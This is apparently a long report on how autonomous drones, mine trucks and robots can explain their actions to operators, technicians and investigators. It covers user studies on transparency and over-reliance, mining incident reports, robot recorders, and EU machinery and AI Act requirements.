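The source of the error may matter even more. The software in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues was wrong because it lacked outside information. When software shows what it considered, a person who knows the commander's intent can notice that the software left it out. The Recommender mishandled conditions already on the map, so people had to search for its errors and redo the arithmetic. Both types of error occur at the refinery. An operator who knows that the crane crew has gone home can reject "boom ahead" at once, but one who doesn't know has to study the camera frame.

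Time pressure is another likely reason. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency doesn't seem to offset the harm from a tight deadline or other work that needs attention. A chart that helps someone with 30 seconds and one task may not help an operator much if they have 20 seconds and several video feeds to watch.

Explanations may also help more on harder cases. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI system. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the more detailed explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. On clear cases, people may already know enough to judge the advice.

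Operators' expertise probably affects whether explanations improve their decisions, but few of these studies can show how much, because most participants were students or online workers. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, studies with experts in more realistic settings, such as ships and nuclear control rooms, have also generally supported transparency.

### What novices and experts notice

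Operators can reject a decision only if they notice something is wrong, and novices and experts look for different signs. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people (11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics and 5 experts) supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

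Novices stepped in earliest, reacting to obvious signs such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. Experts gave the robot time to free itself and intervened when it was exploring inefficiently. They also pointed it away from the trouble spot, while less experienced people often turned it the wrong way. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the danger.

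On average, the robot covered no more ground after a novice intervened than it would have without help. It covered more after an expert or intermediate operator intervened. Yet novices were about as confident as experts. Only 19 people rated their confidence, with novices averaging 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A supervisor should therefore not take a new operator's confidence as a sign of readiness.

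In the third tunnel, unlike the others, the robot did better alone than with human help. It ran into trouble only near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Few people noticed because the robot was still driving smoothly, much as WK006's steady descent made it look as if nothing was wrong.

With only five experts, the differences between groups are uncertain. The statistics also appear to treat each person's four runs as coming from four different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

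The study suggests what explanations should contain, though it didn't test any. A novice who sees a stationary robot needs to know whether it is still trying to free itself. A message such as "Stuck for 5 seconds, trying another route" might keep the novice from intervening too early. In the third tunnel, even an expert would have benefited from the message "entering explored tunnel", because nothing in the robot's movement looked wrong.

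Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. That would work in the tunnels where the robot was stuck, because software can easily detect a lack of progress. In the third tunnel, asking for help would have worked only if the robot could detect that it was making a poor choice.

### The case that explanations increase over-reliance

Critics argue that people use explanations as a substitute for checking. Comparing a chart with a map takes effort, which people tend to avoid when they already have an answer. A tidy list of reasons also makes the advice look already checked. But the reasons often come from the same software as the decision, so they may contain the same mistake, as the "crane detected" message did in the value-of-information example.

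Several results fit this argument. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, people with the more transparent display used the calculator less. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises the most direct evidence, a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. Greater transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from the right advice.

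The same paper describes an experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues (2023) varied how reliable the advice was and told participants its reliability in advance. Greater transparency helped participants reject more of the errors when the advice was unreliable, but not when it was highly reliable. People may look closely at the reasons only when they expect to find a mistake. If so, explanations will be least helpful for catching errors in the most reliable machines, whose operators also have the least practice at catching them.

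The pooled results from the vehicle task are less alarming. With high transparency, people rejected about as much wrong advice as they did with low transparency, and they wrongly rejected less of the right advice. That is a clear gain when a machine's errors do little harm. But designers of machines whose errors can kill may be counting on explanations to help operators catch wrong advice, and the explanations didn't do that here.

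### Remedies that showed little benefit

One proposed remedy is to show how confident the software is, so that people know when to look harder. In the 131-person experiment, 67 participants also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. When it was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice. The two effects cancelled out, and the group did no better overall than the 64 people who had no confidence information. High transparency still made the 67 better at telling right advice from wrong, but the improvement did not differ significantly between low and high confidence, so there was no sign that the label led people to use the chart better.

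Confidence labels worked better in a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft, where low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. A pilot who always rejected that advice would usually have been correct. When low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, rejecting all of it is usually a mistake, and the label gives people a reason to think harder but no indication of what to look for.

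Operators could also be allowed to ask for the reasoning, since they might read it more carefully if they chose to see it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in both their experiments. Participants asked for the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although there was no penalty for asking. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for it. Having the choice did not improve participants' decisions compared with either fixed display.

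People in the first experiment also asked for extra information more often when they thought a mission was difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. An operator with an "explain" button might therefore not press it on a flight that looks simple but passes over people.

The evidence is mixed on whether raising the stakes makes people check advice more. Loft and colleagues found that people verified more advice and rejected more of the wrong advice when a mistake cost more, but their workload also rose. The first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues used a similar payment scheme and found no such improvement. Marking a flight as high-risk takes little effort, but a company shouldn't rely on the label to keep its operators alert.

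### Practice, review and earlier support

Practice with the display looks more promising. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, high transparency did not affect how well people told right advice from wrong in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, people with the high-transparency display did this better than people with the low-transparency one. Each group had only about 29 people, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a brief trial may underestimate what operators could gain after weeks of use.

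Operators can also use the time between flights to practise finding the AI's errors. Dodge and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what should have happened, what did happen and why. In their version, a person predicts what the AI should do, watches what it does, studies the explanation, and then writes down why it acted that way and what it should change. Predicting first gives people their own answer to compare with the AI's action.

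One study compared people who followed a set process for using explanations, which included a prediction step, with people who had the same explanations but no process. All the participants knew strategy games but had no background in AI. Those who followed the process found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. This is good evidence that people need a way of using explanations as well as the explanations themselves. The study tested the whole process, so it can't show how much the prediction step contributed.

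Nobody could complete such a review in 20 seconds. At the refinery, an operator could go through last week's detours, predict what the drone should have done on each, and then look at the camera frames. An operator who found three plumes of steam this way would know what to look for on the next flight.

Designers can also help people form a view before they see the machine's choice. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two kinds of support with 32 professional pilots who had to divert to another airport. A recommendation gives pilots an answer, and they must work backwards to judge whether it is sound. "Continuous support" helps throughout the flight, so they can reason forwards from the situation to a choice. With continuous support, pilots thought more about what lay outside the system's limits. They also decided faster when they had both kinds of support, although the forward reasoning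 could be disrupted.

The pilots' comments suggested that such systems should focus on helping people gather information quickly. A refinery display could do this by showing the gust estimate, the clearance measured by the laser scanner and a camera view of the next leg throughout the flight. An operator who had already seen open sky along the direct leg would have reason to question "boom reported ahead" before reading any explanation.

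## Explanations in plants, mines and warehouses

People other than the refinery operator may need to know why the drone turned. A technician has to repair the drone if it lands with a fault. An engineer has to approve a new version of the detector before it goes into service. If the drone hits something, an investigator has to find the cause, perhaps months later.

| Person | Moment | Decision | Useful explanation at the refinery |
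|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | During the flight | Whether to override the detour | "Boom reported by front camera", with the camera frame |
| Technician | After a stop | Whether it is safe to approach, and what to repair | "Landed after losing radio link. Rotors restart if link returns" |
| Engineer | Before approval | Whether the software is fit for use | The parts of many test images that led the detector to report a boom |
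| Investigator | After an accident | What caused it and how to prevent another | A timed record of readings, decisions, commands and movements |

People who work near a machine without controlling it also need to know what it is about to do.

### A truck turns in front of a water cart

In 2014, autonomous trucks were hauling waste on a night shift at an open-pit mine in Western Australia. A control room operator directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to get under an excavator's bucket. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know the truck's assigned path. When the driver realised where the truck was going, they tried to avoid it, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

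WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* lists several causes. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time after detecting the cart.

The driver could already monitor the truck's path on a display in the cart, but was not fully aware of where the truck would go. Drivers have to watch the road, so they can easily miss a path shown on a screen. A sound when the two paths were about to cross would have been harder to miss, and a sign at the intersection would have worked without any display. The driver needed to know where the truck was going, but had little need to know why.

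WorkSafe Western Australia also found that the mine had inadequate processes for planning and assigning roads in the control system. A better process would keep a new road closed to the trucks until somebody had marked it and told the drivers. Western Australia published a code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015, according to Mining Technology. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that after a collision involving semi-autonomous machinery, the Wilpinjong mine installed a proximity warning and automatic stop system on all its machinery and gave portable units to staff in the area. The mine also put more distance between machines.

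Some collisions have nothing to do with what people knew, and explaining the machines' decisions would not have prevented them. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, one autonomous truck slid into another on a road that heavy rain had made slippery, according to a company spokesperson quoted by Mining Technology.

### When a stopped machine can still move

A technician who walks up to a stopped machine needs to know whether it will stay stopped. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two autonomous trucks that stopped, as they should, when they lost communications because a trailer providing wireless coverage had failed. The mine sent workers to recover the trucks manually, and the trucks drove forward while the workers were trying to board them.

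In a similar incident at a mine in Queensland, communications returned as an excavator's driver was on the way back to the cab, and an autonomous truck began to reverse. The truck hit the excavator before the driver could move the boom out of the way, Australia's Mining Monthly reported.

The message "Stopped: no signal" would faithfully explain why a truck that has lost communications is standing still, but someone about to climb aboard most needs to know that the truck may move when the signal returns. WorkSafe Western Australia recommends that mines clearly define the states in which people can approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. The safest arrangement is a switch that keeps the truck still regardless of its software, with a light showing that someone has used it.

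### Explanations for fault recovery

Once the machine is safe to approach, somebody has to find out what went wrong. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which explanations help people without robotics training diagnose a failure. A simulated robot had to carry an item from a dining table to a kitchen counter but failed for one of six reasons, such as the item being hidden or too far away. Participants had to name the cause and choose a remedy. They did this for six failures without explanations, then for twelve more with either one of four types of explanation or none.

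| Contents of the explanation | Example for a hidden item |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the item |
| Failed action and context | It couldn't find the item because something was hiding it |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning but couldn't find the item |
| All three | It finished scanning but couldn't find the item because something was hiding it |

The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who had made no mistakes in the first round, which left 13 to 15 in each group. They reported improvements in the F1 score instead of simple success rates. For each cause, this score combines precision, *P*, the share of a person's answers naming that cause that were right, with recall, *R*, the share of its cases that the person found:

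*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a participant blames a hidden item for four of the twelve failures, but the item was hidden in only two of those four and in none of the other eight. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and *F*₁ is about 0.67.

People who were told the context got better at identifying causes than people who had no explanation or were told only about the actions. They also chose remedies better than people who had no explanation, though the overall evidence for this was weaker. Das and colleagues recommend including both context and history, but the case for history is less clear. They report that explanations with history did significantly better than no explanation, but not that they did better than explanations without history.

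The researchers then trained a neural network to write the fullest type of explanation. In a simulated office that it had not trained on, its explanations exactly matched the correct ones 82% of the time on average. In a second study with 41 people, these explanations helped participants identify causes. Participants also chose remedies better with them than with no explanation, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

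Das and colleagues conclude that the network's explanations were as effective as ones written by hand. With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. They also chose the network that did best, out of ten they trained, on the same office simulations that participants later saw, so the network may do worse elsewhere.

In later research, LeMasurier and colleagues compared people's ratings of early and late failure messages, and tests of HEXAR, the household robot's explanation system, checked whether its messages named the right cause. Neither result shows how many repairs succeeded, which is what a warehouse manager would most want to know.

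### What plant operators asked for

EXPLAIN was a research project on AI in process industries, such as power generation, mining and paper-making. It ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its eight industrial cases included finding faults in a power plant, monitoring vibration in machinery, forecasting how a pulp mill's process would develop and inspecting circuit boards. The project's control room operators supervise a plant rather than a drone or robot, and the AI only advises them.

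The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, reports that operators wanted to know how certain a prediction was, whether something similar had happened before and what had worked then. They also wanted to keep control of the final decision. People inspecting circuit boards needed to see which quality criterion a board had failed and where the defect was. They also needed to know who had labelled the training images and when the model was last updated.

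The interest in past cases comes from how operators already work. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a measurement drifted, operators first looked for a cause in up to eight hours of recent data. If they couldn't find one, they searched back weeks, months or a year for a similar situation and looked at what had worked.

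A refinery display could do the same with past detours. A message such as "Three of the last four booms reported here were steam" would give the operator a good reason to check the camera, but the display could show it only if somebody had recorded how each detour turned out.

The most detailed case came from the Boxberg power plant in Germany. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, trained a neural network on data from normal operation to reproduce the plant's sensor readings. The network reproduces unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large error suggests something is wrong. Each sensor's share of the total error then shows where to look. If three sensors had errors of 6, 3 and 1 on a common scale, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%.

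Operators rated the chart of these shares as the most helpful explanation because it would show them where to send a field worker. But a large share doesn't prove the fault is at that sensor. Lambert (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, distinguishes the variables that influenced a fault detector from the root cause, which may lie outside the period the detector flagged. At Boxberg, for example, a blockage upstream might show up first as an odd pressure reading downstream.

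The operators agreed that the AI could raise alerts but should never intervene by itself. They also worried about a feature that let them help retrain the model by rejecting alerts, because a colleague who habitually rejected them could train it to stop reporting real faults.

### What EXPLAIN measured

Three of the project's studies tested explanations with plant operators.

| Study | Test | Result |
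|---|---|---|
| Dix and colleagues | Five operators rated parts of a dashboard | All gave the chart of sensor shares the top rating |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five operators tried a prototype with past cases and a ranking of sensors | Four chose the combination as best for understanding predictions |
| Brorsson and colleagues | Operators used explanations to predict a hidden forecast | 4 of 13 relied on the explanations |

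The last result is the most informative because it shows what operators did with the explanations. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered the model's forecast with a piece of paper and asked operators to work out what it was from the explanations. Most ignored the explanations and used the sensors they normally check. This is sensible because the sensors don't depend on the model, but operators who rely on them may not learn when the model is likely to be wrong. Some also struggled because the dashboard left out sensors they were used to.

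None of the three studies measured whether explanations led to better decisions or fewer stoppages. The Boxberg dashboard ran on exported data, not in the live plant. The pulp mill prototype had incorrect sensor names. Zhang and colleagues discovered this too late to fix it, and it may have affected their results.

The EXPLAIN project guidebook also lists wider use of AI and better-informed decisions among the benefits of explanations, but gives no figures. ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a results leaflet from the European programme behind the project, reports that an inspection tool saves time and money, again without figures. It does show that companies have adopted some of the work, with Viking Analytics releasing a vibration monitoring tool and Prodrive using the inspection tool internally. These companies evidently find the tools useful, but their adoption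 doesn't show how much the explanations contribute.

### Approving a system

An engineer deciding whether to approve a system has more time than an operator and can look for patterns across many cases. In the circuit board project, users suggested that a confusing heatmap might mean the model had misread the image, and that engineers could add such images to the model's training data. Heatmaps for object detectors can also show that a robot relies on the wrong part of a scene.

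Approval also depends on much besides explanation. An engineer would have to reject a robot that reacts too slowly to a person's hand, however well it explains its movements. Kube and colleagues assessed 324 robot foundation models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, speed and the cost of integration. They used a language model to make most of the judgements and checked its accuracy against experts' judgements. Even the best robot models met only a fraction of the criteria.

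### A log with a gap

On 19 March 2025, a Tekever AR3 drone crashed during a training flight at Aberporth Airport in Wales. It had been flying for 19 minutes in good weather when it suddenly pitched down, banked sharply and hit the ground. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) reported that the manufacturer's safety department thought the most probable cause was a failed servo, a motor that moves a control surface.

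The drone's log contained the commands it had received from the ground and the positions its software had sent to the servos, but not the positions the servos reached. If the log shows that the software sent a command to level a control surface just before the dive, the software may have been working properly while a servo jammed, but the log has no record of whether the servo moved. The manufacturer intends to record a feedback signal from every servo.

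With that signal, an investigator could compare the angle the software commanded with the angle the servo reached. If the software commanded 0 degrees and the servo went to 20, the fault is probably in the servo. If the servo went to 0, the investigator should next check the linkage between the servo and the surface. A record of the software's reasons would not have filled this gap, because the software may have made the right decision.

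### A recorder for robots

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, propose a standard recorder for robots, like an airliner's flight recorder. They call it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to use social robots, which interact directly with people, without one. Their draft would also suit many industrial machines. It has separate fields for the movement the software commanded and the movement that followed, a distinction missing from the Tekever log. Other fields hold sensor readings, camera frames, the robot's decisions and the reasons for them.

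Every record includes the time and a checksum, a short code that helps detect changes to the data. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. The researchers would also like robots to use the records to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they note that a robot would then have to read from its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule. A separate display could read a copy instead.

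The draft makes the fields for demanded movements, actual movements and reasons optional. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still leave the same gap as the Tekever drone did. Companies also have to choose how often to record decision data and how much to store, apart from any legal duty to keep it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists both questions, along with privacy, as topics for further research.

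The crash of the Watchkeeper drone WK006 at Boscombe Down shows why a recorder's sampling rate and capacity matter. WK006's software checked for a touchdown over a tenth of a second, so a recorder that took one reading a second could have missed the jolt. The proposed recorder overwrites its oldest records when it is full. If it held only ten minutes of data, it would have lost the first of WK006's three approaches by the time of the crash.

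*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of such a recorder in a staged warehouse accident. A volunteer playing a worker called Paul wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps with lifting. In the story, Paul scuffled with a colleague, then went back to work alone and dropped a box on his face. Paul blamed the exoskeleton for not responding, while his manager thought Paul had been too upset to control it. Two volunteer investigators, who didn't know the script, interviewed everyone and read the data.

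The recorder's data largely settled the argument about the box. All the readings dropped to zero at the time of the fall, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. In a real case, they would also have to rule out a fault in the recorder or its wireless link. The investigators were much less sure whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The data showed no arm movement from the exoskeleton, but the recorder had no readings from the sensors on Paul's muscles because of an unplanned fault.

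The investigators recommended a failsafe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load when it loses power, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. Both recommendations required only a record of what the machine was doing, not an explanation of a complex decision.

The reason logged for a robot's decision may come from its planner or from a language model that generated it afterwards, so the log should record which. If the log also stored the inputs and the software version, investigators could rerun the decision and check whether the logged reason is correct.

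### Two seconds or twenty

An investigator can take months over a record, but an operator's time depends on the hazard. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still work:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs

One example is an overloaded power line, which heats up and expands until it disconnects automatically. The operator has to act early enough for the load to drop before then.

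Suppose a crane swings its boom into the refinery drone's path 20 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second, the drone would hit it in two seconds. If the drone can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within one second. For the detour, suppose that sending the command and turning the drone take two of the operator's 20 seconds, and that noticing the message, reading it and studying the camera frame take another 12.

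| | Boom swings into the path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it is too late | 2 s | 20 s |
| Time left to start the action | 1 s | 18 s |
| Time to notice, read and check | 12 s | 12 s |
| Time left to think | None | 6 s |

The drone has to brake for the boom automatically. For the detour, the operator has six seconds to think, which may be enough to tell steam from steel. But an operator with three other drones to watch could easily spend those six seconds on them.

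An automatic response can also give the operator a minute to decide instead of one second. After braking, the drone could hover at a safe distance and show the operator the boom, the remaining battery and the possible routes.

### Geofences, emergency stops and runtime monitors

Automatic protection doesn't depend on an operator reading anything, but each kind covers only some hazards.

| Safeguard | What it does at the refinery | Main weakness |
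|---|---|---|
| Geofence, a mapped boundary the drone must not cross | Keeps the drone away from a flare stack | Doesn't cover a crane that arrives inside the permitted area |
| Emergency stop | Lets a person halt the drone | Needs somebody to act in time, and cutting the rotors in flight would drop the drone |
| Runtime monitor | Steers the drone away if it gets too close to pipework | Fails if its sensors give wrong distances |
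| Explanation | Helps the operator judge whether the detour makes sense | The operator may miss it, misread it or have no time for it |

Explanations are most useful when several actions are safe enough and the best one depends on information the machine doesn't have. For example, a runtime monitor can enforce five metres of clearance, but it can't determine whether a detour is worth the battery power it uses.

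Safeguards also need explaining. When a geofence stops a drone, an operator who sees only that it is hovering may keep ordering it forward or switch the geofence off. A message such as "Stopped at boundary of flare zone" would prevent either mistake.

### Verification or explanation

Some engineers would spend the money on verification, which means showing by proof or systematic testing that a system meets a stated requirement. A verified monitor works the same way however busy the day is, while an explanation depends on a person who may be tired. The experiments with the Recommender support this view, since fuller displays did not help people reject more of its wrong advice. Kube and colleagues call for building safety and real-time performance into systems that people can audit. Even the EXPLAIN project advises companies to consider explainability only after the AI performs well.

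The argument is convincing for hazards that engineers can define in advance. If a refinery can verify that the drone always stays five metres from pipework, it shouldn't rely on an operator reading a message to keep the drone that far away.

Verification, however, covers only the requirements and assumptions that engineers wrote down. Even with a correct proof that the haul truck would brake whenever it detected a vehicle, the truck would still have hit the water cart, because it was too close and moving too fast by the time it detected the cart. The missing safeguards were a marked intersection and a driver who knew about it. WK006's landing software likewise followed its rules, which didn't allow for a cloud just below the altimeters.

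Explanations can help engineers find gaps in their testing. Suppose the refinery drone's monitor intervenes 40 times in a month, and the engineers see in the log that 35 of those interventions were beside the same steam vent. The monitor may have worked perfectly each time, but the engineers would now know that they hadn't tested the detector with enough steam.

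## What law and technical standards require

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to design certain robots sold in the European Union to tell people what the robots are about to do and why. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers don't have to redesign robots they placed on the market under the directive before that date, so many machines already at work in warehouses will never meet the new requirement.

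### A plan and a reason

Annex III lists health and safety requirements for the design of machines, and the duty is in its section on ergonomics, 1.1.6. That section requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking several principles into account. Under principle (g), a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy must, "where relevant", inform operators of the actions it has planned, in a form they can understand. The clause gives "what it is going to do and why" as an example.

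Suppose a warehouse robot carries pallets to packing stations. A neural network finds people in its camera images, and a planner chooses its route. When a fallen pallet blocks aisle 5, the robot shows "Taking aisle 7: aisle 5 blocked" on a small screen. That message would very probably satisfy the clause. The clause sets no deadline for the message. It also sets no test of whether the stated reason is the true one, so a language model's plausible guess might pass too. It covers only planned actions, so the robot wouldn't have to explain a sudden stop afterwards.

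"Where relevant" is also open to dispute. Because the aim is to reduce stress, a manufacturer could argue that a reason is irrelevant in a fenced area where nobody works near the robot.

Annex III uses "operator" for anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, so it includes repair technicians. It may not include someone who supervises the robot from a control room, because the definitions for mobile machines call a driver "an operator" but a supervisor only "a person". Supervising a robot is arguably a way of operating it, but the wording leaves this unclear. Someone who only works nearby, like the water cart driver at the Australian mine, is an "exposed person", and the clause doesn't entitle them to the message.

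The official consolidated text of 29 May 2026 left this clause unchanged but added emergency procedures that let authorities speed up or waive some checks on machines the EU needs in a crisis. A July 2026 amendment, not included in that text, matters much more for robots because it changed how the EU's AI rules apply to machinery.

### Which machines are "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only machines that keep learning while in use. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give this reading some support by referring to machines that can "learn to perform new actions" and to risks from the intended evolution of a product's behaviour during its life.

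Intertek (2025), a product-testing company, reads the regulation more broadly. It notes that most machine learning models have fixed parameters after deployment, but it thinks the regulation concerns a system's capability and not solely when it learns. On that view, the warehouse robot's neural network might count even though its weights never change after the sale.

Manufacturers are still waiting for official guidance on the EU Machinery Regulation. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the European Commission has released only four draft chapters. The editorial group has not fully approved the chapter on AI safety functions and is still finishing the one on autonomous mobile machines. The complete guide is due by the end of 2026 and will not be legally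 binding. Technical standards also have gaps. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report by CECE, Europe's construction equipment association, describes a review of how well existing standards cover AI safety functions and autonomous behaviour. The Commission plans to cite standards with restrictions where the review finds gaps.

A planner that follows written rules and never learns is outside the narrow reading and probably outside the broad one. The duty to give reasons therefore applies mainly to machines that run on neural networks, where the reasons for a decision are hardest to find. The manufacturer of a rule-based planner could look up the reasons for its decisions but may have no duty to show them, even though Watchkeeper WK006 showed that written rules can confuse a crew just as badly as neural networks.

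### A year of decision records

Section 1.2.1 requires self-evolving machines to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software that performs a safety function. Manufacturers must make this recording possible and ensure that the data is kept for one year after collection. The record is "exclusively" for showing a national authority that the machine meets Annex III, and the authority must give reasons for requesting it.

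If the warehouse robot's neural network makes it stop for a person, the system has to record data about that decision. The clause doesn't cover the planner's choice of aisle 7 to save time, because that isn't a safety function. It also doesn't list what the data must contain. One manufacturer might keep only the time of each stop, while another might also keep the camera frame, the detection and the confidence score, which an investigator would need to find out why the robot stopped. The clause gives operators no right to see the data. A company that wants to learn from its robots' detours should plan a separate log.

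A second record applies to machines of every kind. It logs interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and it must remain available for five years after each upload. Two years after an accident, an authority could therefore still find out which version was running, but the data behind the decision might be gone.

### Alerts for a remote supervisor

Section 3.2.4 applies to mobile machines that can work without constant human control. Where relevant, they must have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a person elsewhere, and they must not be able to run when it is off. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. It must also alert the supervisor to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that requires intervention.

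Under European Union rules, a supervisor can use this function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. Ordering the robot to take a different aisle would need a separate control. The supervisor mostly has to decide whether to stop the robot, and a clear warning may be enough for that.

| Event in the warehouse | What the robot has to tell people | What the system has to record |
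|---|---|---|
| It plans a route round a fallen pallet | The plan and the reason, if the robot is self-evolving and the duty is relevant | Nothing specific |
| Its neural network stops it for a person | An alert, if the supervisor has to intervene | Decision data for one year, if the system is self-evolving |
| It gets stuck across a fire exit | An alert | Decision data only if a safety system was involved |
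| A technician installs new safety software | Which software is installed, in an easily accessible form | The version, for five years |

Another clause, section 1.2.2, says that if a control can perform several different actions, the machine must clearly display which one it will perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. Watchkeeper's Master Override, which could also change the height at which the software started checking for a touchdown, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, but the regulation exempts machines designed specially for military use.

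### Whether drones count as machinery

Article 2 of the Machinery Regulation excludes "means of transport by air", but not machinery mounted on them. A delivery drone clearly falls under that exclusion. The refinery drone carries only its own camera. The European Union explains in the recitals that it wanted to separate the risks of a machine's function from those of transporting goods, people or animals, so a lawyer could argue that an inspection drone like this one isn't a means of transport.

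A second exclusion removes aeronautical products that come under the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, but only to the extent that aviation law covers the relevant safety requirements. Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends on the risk. The EU's product rules for drones, Delegated Regulation 2019/945, similarly require drones with a class label to meet machinery requirements only for risks unrelated to flight safety.

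A drone's detour around a crane concerns flight safety, so aviation law governs it, and the duty to say "what and why" most likely doesn't apply. If the refinery fitted the drone with a powered arm for cleaning pipes, the regulation would cover the arm, because it would be machinery mounted on an aircraft.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to make them transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits, the risks it can create and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Most of this is documentation that people read before they start work, and Article 13 doesn't require a message each time a machine changes its plan.

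Article 14 is closer to the refinery operator's situation. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
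- stop the system in a safe state.

Giving a reason for each decision would help with the third of these, but Article 14 lets providers choose how to achieve it. Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because fuller displays did not help people reject more wrong advice in the vehicle experiments. Article 12 also requires automatic logs, which companies generally have to keep for at least six months.

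The AI in a drone or robot can count as high-risk if it is a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. It can also count as high-risk if it is meant for a use on the high-risk list, such as identifying people remotely by their faces or monitoring workers' performance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude AI that solely improves performance, efficiency or convenience. The warehouse robot's person detector would have a safety function. A planner that only finds the quickest aisle would not, but it could still be a safety component because the definition also includes any component whose failure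 endangers people.

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment for safety systems with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. If the robot's fixed neural network doesn't count as self-evolving, the robot may not need the assessment and may fall outside the high-risk category.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that do and don't count as high-risk. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers writing about what the draft means for robots, note that it creates no new obligations. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the July amendment, so the draft's account of machinery is partly out of date.

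### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Section B of the AI Act's product list already included drones, and the amendment moved machinery there too. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in this section, so Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to an AI system that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a robot or a drone. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

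| Type of AI | Original date | Date now in force | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed high-risk use, such as monitoring workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| A safety component of a robot | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No, through new machinery requirements |
| A safety component of a drone | No fixed date | No fixed date | No, through future aviation rules |

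A warehouse could therefore have to apply Article 14 to its picker-monitoring software eight months before the equivalent requirements apply to the robots that drive among the pickers.

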